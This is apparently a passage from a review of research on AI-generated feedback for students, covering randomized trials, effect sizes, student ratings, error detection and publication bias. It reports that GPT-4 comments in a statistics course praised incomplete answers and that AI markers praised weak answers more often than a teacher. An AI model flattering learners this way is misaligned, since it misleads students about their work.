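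Students with the same score also got different help. On a multiple-choice question about averages, some students who had missed one option received definitions of the concepts involved, while others were told only which option they had missed. Some comments praised incomplete answers, partly because the platform's instructions to GPT-4 were to use "positive, motivating language" consistently.

In an end-of-course survey, 93% of respondents rated the comments as useful. Many of the comments probably were, since most contained no error and the course normally offers no individual feedback. But the students weren't asked to find mistakes, and someone who has just got a question wrong may not know enough to recognize a wrong explanation of it.

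## Studies of what AI feedback does for learners

Most students in the Munich statistics course rated GPT-4's comments as useful, but the study didn't measure whether anyone learned from them. To measure learning, researchers have to test students later without the AI and compare them with students who received different feedback or none. In trials that did this, AI feedback often improved the work students did with it. The effect on later work without the AI was usually smaller, and in several trials researchers couldn't detect one.

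Most of these studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), which lets readers compare results from different tests:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation within the groups

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile, and an effect of 0.5 to about the 69th. Hedges' g is this effect size with a small correction for sample size.

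### Feedback research before AI

A teacher can give only a score, mark an answer right or wrong, give the correct answer, or explain the error. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 435 studies with more than 61,000 participants and found that feedback had an average effect size of 0.48 on learning. The effect depended heavily on how much information the feedback contained. In the earlier research the paper reviews, specific written comments were more effective than grades, and praise was the least effective.

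That research also sorts feedback by what it is about. Suppose a student miscalculates a greatest common divisor. The teacher could point out that the second remainder is wrong (the task), suggest checking each division by multiplying back (the process), or advise the student to test the result before handing it in (self-regulation). The teacher could also say that the student is good at mathematics (the self), which gives the student nothing to correct.

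In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 effects and found that feedback improved performance on average, with an effect size of 0.41. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse, and sampling error couldn't explain this. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback helps when it directs attention to the task and often hurts when it directs attention to the learner's self-esteem (summarized by Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025, in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*). This could be a problem for AI comments, since the AI markers in the study by Zhao and colleagues praised the weakest answers at least twice as often as the teacher did.

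The measured effect of feedback also depends on when learners are tested. Kaliisa and colleagues cite a 1995 analysis of feedback from computers, in which the average effect was 0.80 on immediate tests (22 studies) and 0.35 on delayed tests (nine studies). Although the averages come from different numbers of studies, the gap is a reason for caution about trials that test people immediately.

### Explaining an error or guiding the learner to fix it

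In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 American adults to write equations for fencing problems. All of them had just failed a simpler question of this kind. In one problem, a rectangular yard uses 500 feet of fencing and has a 10-foot gate that needs none, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Each participant attempted three problems and received one of four kinds of feedback, assigned at random. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the explanations and ran the chats.

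| Feedback | What a participant saw after a wrong answer | Average time for the session |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The correct equation | 6.8 minutes |
| Generic explanation | The correct equation, a prepared explanation and a diagram | 6.8 minutes |
| Personalized explanation | The same, plus two or three sentences on the participant's own error | 7.3 minutes |
| Socratic tutoring | A chat that at first withheld the answer and asked guiding questions | 13.3 minutes |

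One participant in the Socratic group began with x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, how the gate changed it, and whether the gate took up the whole side. The participant then wrote the correct equation. Participants corrected 131 of their 206 errors (64%) through such chats.

The five-question test came a few minutes later. The Socratic group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than the average of the two explanation groups on the three questions that were harder versions of the practice problems. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit. The difference on these three questions only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and the Socratic group had no advantage on the other two. The chats also took about six extra minutes, and no group spent that time on additional practice problems, which might have helped just as much.

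In this trial, personalized explanations that identified a student's own mistake had no detectable advantage over generic ones, even though identifying the mistake seems like one of the most useful things an AI marker could do. Explaining the correct answer also didn't reliably help more than just showing it. Asher and colleagues suggest that the personalized text may have been redundant because students also got a good generic explanation, and that beginners may not know enough to use explanations.

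All four groups, including people who had only seen correct equations, improved from 15% to 64% of the available points on the kind of question they had failed at the start. Some of that improvement would probably have happened without any feedback, because the trial admitted only people who had just got the question wrong, and some of them may just have been careless.

In the Socratic group, each error that a participant corrected in the chat was associated with a test score 0.41 SD higher, after controlling for the number of problems they had solved on the first attempt. Asher and colleagues take this as support for tutoring that continues until the learner succeeds. But people who respond well to hints may have understood more to begin with.

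### Better revisions and later work without help

Students often use feedback to revise the same piece of work, and a better revision is easier to achieve than lasting learning. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested a system called FeedbackWriter in an economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For a random half of the students, the assistants saw an AI-generated comment for each rubric item, which they could adopt, edit or dismiss. For the other half, they wrote comments without AI. The two halves swapped for the second essay.

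Students whose assistants had AI suggestions wrote revisions that were 0.50 SD better, and the gain was larger when the assistants adopted more of the suggested criticism. But the two groups did equally well on a test after the revision. One suggested comment is a question about who bears the burden of a tax, with an instruction to consider both sides of the market. A student who had discussed only consumers could add a sentence about producers, which would improve the essay even if the student still didn't understand why the burden is shared.

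*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes four other randomized trials that had similar results. In each, only some participants received AI feedback. Meyer and colleagues studied 459 pupils writing essays in English as a foreign language. Zhou and colleagues, and Pankiewicz and Baker, each studied about 250 programming students and used AI to explain error messages. Kinder and colleagues studied 269 trainee teachers and used AI to comment on their reasoning about a case. In a fifth trial, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a random half of 153 students in a course on mathematical proofs got access to an AI support system earlier than the other half.

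| Trial | AI feedback or support compared with | Work done with the AI | Later work without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Comments by assistants alone | Revisions 0.50 SD better | No detectable difference |
| Meyer and colleagues | No feedback | Revisions 0.19 SD better | New essay 0.13 SD better, not significant |
| Zhou and colleagues | Ordinary error messages | Slightly higher scores, fewer students stuck | Almost all benefits disappeared |
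| Pankiewicz and Baker | Ordinary error messages | Less confusion and frustration reported | Same scores, in 27 minutes instead of 33 |
| Kinder and colleagues | Fixed feedback written by experts | Not reported | Better justifications, equally accurate decisions |
| *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* | Later access | Homework 2.56 points higher | Midterm 2.47 points lower, not significant |

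A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In the trial by Meyer and colleagues, the p-value of 0.259 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.36 SD for the new essay, so the feedback could have helped there as much as it helped with revisions. The result from the proof course is clearer, because the midterm interval of −5.60 to 0.66 points makes a substantial benefit unlikely, even though early access had improved homework.

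The study of trainee teachers is the best evidence that comments on one piece of work can improve the next. It also used a tougher comparison, because the control group read feedback from experts. The effect on the trainees' justifications was small, equivalent to about 0.26 standard deviations. The trainees who received AI feedback also wrote much longer texts than the control group, and the raters may have given some credit for length.

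Small changes to the content of feedback can affect revision. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) had 321 Japanese high-school students answer seven multiple-choice biology questions. After a wrong answer, students read feedback written by GPT-5 and tried again. The standard version pointed out the error and gave an explanation without revealing the answer. Each of five other versions added either highlighted keywords, steps for revising, advanced knowledge, complete coverage of the reasoning, or encouragement. The researchers chose the version at random for each question.

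Students did best with the standard version and significantly worse with the versions that included revision steps, advanced knowledge or encouragement. Across the six versions, between 46.9% and 64.2% of first revisions were right. More than half of the encouraging messages lacked concrete guidance on what to revise, which fits the older finding that praise does little for learning.

The questions had about five options each, so a student who knew only that the first choice was wrong would guess right about a quarter of the time. Students did far better than that with all six versions, but a student who had misread the question might correct the mistake after seeing only the word "wrong". No group received only that word, so it is unknown how much the explanations contributed. Furuhashi and colleagues describe the result as short-term support and make no claim about lasting learning.

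### Access to an AI tutor during a course

A university trial found that access to an AI tutor lowered grades. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 University of Maryland instructors, who taught 2,379 students, either to add an AI assistant to their course website in fall 2025 or to teach without it. The assistant used GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected. According to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, the provost had asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students.

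Among sections of the same course, those with access to the AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower and recorded participation in online activities, such as discussions and quizzes, 0.90 SD lower. Across all the courses, including some that the researchers had matched only with similar courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, mentions only the larger grade difference.

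It is hard to see how the tutor could have caused a drop of this size. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those used it only once. If the tutor affected only its users, they must have lost an average of

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

which would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. A few conversations with a chatbot can't plausibly do that.

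Access to the tutor may have changed a course in other ways, for example if instructors relied on it and offered less help themselves. The two groups of instructors may also have differed by chance. Each group had only 15 instructors, who set their own activities and usually their own grading standards, so a few strict graders could shift the average.

Even if the effect is real, it isn't evidence about feedback, because only 0.7% of requests to the tutor asked for feedback on a student's own work, while 73.8% asked for information, explanations or solutions. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students toward an answer.

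Other recent trials of AI tutors and study aids found gains:

- *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports an effect of 0.32 SD, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. Instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes.
- Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it with or without ordinary AI tools. Access raised scores on a test without AI by 0.27 SD, and the gains were still there a week later.
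- Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of their 334 university students an AI tutor along with a textbook. These students scored 0.23 SD higher on a test than those who had only the textbook.
- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found a gain of 0.33 SD in school science compared with ordinary revision. But 31% of the students missed the final test, including more from the control group than from the AI group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.
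- Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away*, a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, found gains of only 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year from Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo.

Khanmigo's small effect may be due to how seldom students used it. Asher and colleagues cite trial data showing that students turned to it in just 17% of sessions where they got something wrong. Asher and colleagues' own Socratic tutor started a chat after every attempt, so participants didn't have to ask for help.

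Researchers disagree on whether a tutor should withhold answers. Asher and colleagues cite a trial in high-school mathematics in which an unrestricted chatbot reduced learning. A version limited to hints did not reduce learning, but it was no better than a textbook and notes. In contrast, Fischer and colleagues found that students learned more with unrestricted access than when they had to read on their own first. The two trials differed in age group, subject and task, and Fischer's university students, who were preparing for a paid exam, may have had more reason to use the tutor to understand the material.

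### Records from live courses

Course platforms record how thousands of students use feedback, but students who receive or read more of it usually differ from the others to begin with. *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) analyzed three periods of an online web-development course in which o3-mini, GPT-5-mini and then GPT-5.5 wrote hints about incorrect code. Students who received a hint did better on their next attempts in several comparisons. But longer hints were associated with a lower chance that the next submission was correct, more remaining attempts and a longer wait before resubmitting.

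The length of the hints may not have caused this. A language model has more to write about a program with five faults than about one with a missing bracket, and the program with five faults is also less likely to be right on the next attempt. The statistical model adjusted for differences in students' overall ability and exercises' overall difficulty, but these adjustments can't fully account for how bad a particular submission was.

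Long hints could still be harmful. Half of all resubmissions after a wrong first attempt came within a minute, which leaves little time to read a long message. In the later two periods, when a student had no recent hint on an exercise, the platform chose at random between a hint about one issue and a broader diagnosis. Comparing these two formats would therefore be fairer than comparing lengths. Mihaylova and colleagues recommend an experiment that limits hint length.

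Students who had received hints in one part of the course were also less likely to solve the final-project exercises for that part, which came without direct AI feedback. Again, the hints may not be the cause. The platform gave them only after wrong submissions, so students who struggled received more of them. In the later periods, students also had to opt in to receive hints. The records don't show whether students read the hints or used other AI tools, including the course's own chat assistant.

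Selection bias can also make a tool look effective. Barshay describes a study of 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona who had access to an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. The students who used it more may have been more motivated and would have scored higher even without it.

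Students may also ignore the feedback. For *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) collected 20,255 essay drafts from 1,899 university students learning English. Their systems produced 144,790 comments on language errors, and students viewed 19,470 (13%) of them. Half of the students never opened the feedback page.

Comparing students who opened the page with those who didn't would mostly measure diligence. Coyne and colleagues could have made a better comparison, because each student received comments from three systems in turn during the course. But students weren't tested before and after, so the study doesn't report learning gains.

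### Student ratings and measured benefits

Students usually rate AI feedback favorably. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, analyzed 2,988 cases in which Estonian students had an AI tool comment on an essay and then assessed the comments. Students called the AI unhelpful in about a tenth of the assessments, and in a higher share toward the end of the semester.

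Students can rate AI feedback highly even when its benefits are small or undetectable. In the trial by Pankiewicz and Baker, 81% of students rated the AI's explanations as very or extremely useful, but their test scores were no higher than the control group's. Pupils in the trial by Meyer and colleagues rated AI comments 1.19 standard deviations more useful than the control group rated a general instruction to revise, but the comments improved their revisions by 0.19 standard deviations.

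Ratings were also more favorable than the learning results in the fencing experiment. Asher and colleagues report that people who received explanations rated their feedback 0.45 SD more effective than people who saw only the correct answer. However, this comparison counts the Socratic group among those who received explanations. Without that group, the difference is

0.45 − 0.34 / 3 ≈ 0.34 SD

where 0.34 is also the amount by which the Socratic group's ratings exceeded those of the other two explanation groups. A similar estimate from the published test statistics puts the learning advantage of written explanations over the bare correct answer at only about 0.1 SD, which could easily be due to chance. So readers clearly liked explanations, but it is uncertain whether they learned anything extra from them.

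Students' ratings of feedback sometimes matched how much it helped them. The Socratic group rated its feedback highest and also learned the most on the practiced problems. In the biology study, students revised best with the standard feedback, which they rated well, and worse with feedback that included advanced knowledge, which they rated low. The exception was feedback with revision steps, which students liked even though they revised significantly less well with it than with the standard version. Learners can also fail to notice a benefit. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, access to AI raised students' test scores but not their estimates of how much they knew.

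Teachers and students judged feedback differently in the study by Coyne and colleagues. Four experienced teachers rated a sample of the comments. The two systems that used a language model to write comments averaged 4.51 and 4.36 out of 5, while the system that filled in fixed templates averaged 3.14. The templates scored lower mainly because they rarely explained what was wrong and why. Students pressed "like" for 90% of the template comments they rated, compared with 95% and 93% for the other two systems. They rated only about 3% of the comments they viewed, so most students' opinions are unknown.

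Developers can't easily replace these ratings with a model's predictions. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) had six models predict how the biology students would rate feedback. When the models saw none of a student's other ratings, the correlation between their predictions and that student's actual ratings was often only about 0.1. The models also predicted overly high ratings for highly detailed feedback.

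### Whether learners notice wrong feedback

Lu and colleagues cite a study that found that errors in AI comments can harm learning. They also cite one in which students rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments on their academic writing and fewer than 20% of their instructors', without knowing who had written them. The students may have rejected some correct comments and accepted some wrong ones.

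None of the trials in this section was designed to measure how often learners detect wrong feedback, or to test whether seeing the AI's confidence helps them. The records from Coyne and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often students report errors. Teachers judged between 4% and 8% of the sampled comments factually incorrect, depending on the system and the sample. At 4%, about 780 of the 19,470 comments that students viewed would have been wrong. Students reported only 20 comments as wrong, or about one for every 39 errors. Many students may have noticed errors without reporting them, so the true detection rate could be much higher, but a developer who relied on such reports would miss nearly all the errors.

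Students who lack the relevant knowledge are unlikely to be good at spotting errors in AI feedback. In *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores*, Allen, Shanker and Rebello (2025) asked physics students to rate GPT-4o's feedback on their written arguments. Most found it "mostly accurate", and those who had answered the physics question wrongly gave it about the same ratings as those who had answered it correctly. Allen and colleagues call this promising. But nobody checked the accuracy of the feedback, so the similar ratings could mean that it was good for both groups or that neither group could judge it.

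A confidence value next to each comment would help only if it were lower for wrong comments. For yes-or-no decisions, the stated confidence of AI markers had an AUROC of about 0.61. Suppose confidence in comments were equally informative and normally distributed, and 7% of comments were wrong, as in the Munich course. A student who double-checked the least confident tenth of the comments would then look at about 18% of the wrong ones, compared with 10% for a random tenth. Most wrong comments would still appear with fairly high confidence.

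### Pooled estimates and publication bias

Kaliisa and colleagues combined 41 studies, covering 4,813 students, that compared AI feedback with feedback from people. Students performed slightly better with AI feedback (g = 0.25), but the 95% interval ran from −0.11 to 0.60. Their opinions of AI feedback were slightly lower, by 0.20, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.27. Kaliisa and colleagues conclude that AI feedback is potentially as effective as human feedback.

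The interval for performance makes it unlikely that AI feedback is much worse than human feedback on average, but it doesn't show that the two are equal, because it includes a considerable advantage for AI. To show equality, researchers have to choose in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then rule out anything larger. *StudentBench* (2026) did this for tutoring toward the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. It set the limit at 0.25 SD in either direction and found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. By that standard, the result from Kaliisa and colleagues is inconclusive.

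Estimates are larger when the comparison group has no automated feedback. *Automated feedback and writing*, a 2023 analysis by Fleckenstein and colleagues, combined 20 studies of software that comments on writing and found an average effect of 0.55. Two similar analyses found 0.59 and 0.86. This is to be expected, because some feedback usually helps more than none. Differences between the groups at the start also inflate some of these figures. When Fleckenstein and colleagues ignored scores from before the feedback, their estimate rose from 0.55 to 0.77. Many of the programs in such analyses, including Grammarly and Criterion, predate today's language models.

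All of these averages are probably too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and each study has 25 students per group. A difference is then statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.57. If journals published only significant gains, every published effect would be at least about 0.57, almost three times the true effect, and averaging many studies would not correct the error.

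*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* found strong evidence of severe publication bias in 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education, a field that includes much more than feedback. After correction, the average effect was 0.196, about a third of the uncorrected figure, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.323. The corrected average is close to the gains of 0.23 to 0.27 SD in the experiments by Asher, Fischer, Contractor and their colleagues, although those measured different kinds of help.

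Even if the average effect is correct, it is a poor guide to any particular product. The review estimates that the true effect in a new setting could lie anywhere from −1.52 to 1.91 SD, a range that includes both serious harm and enormous benefit. The review found no type of AI, student or subject with consistent gains. Studies published after 2023, when chatbots were widely available, had about the same average effect as earlier ones.
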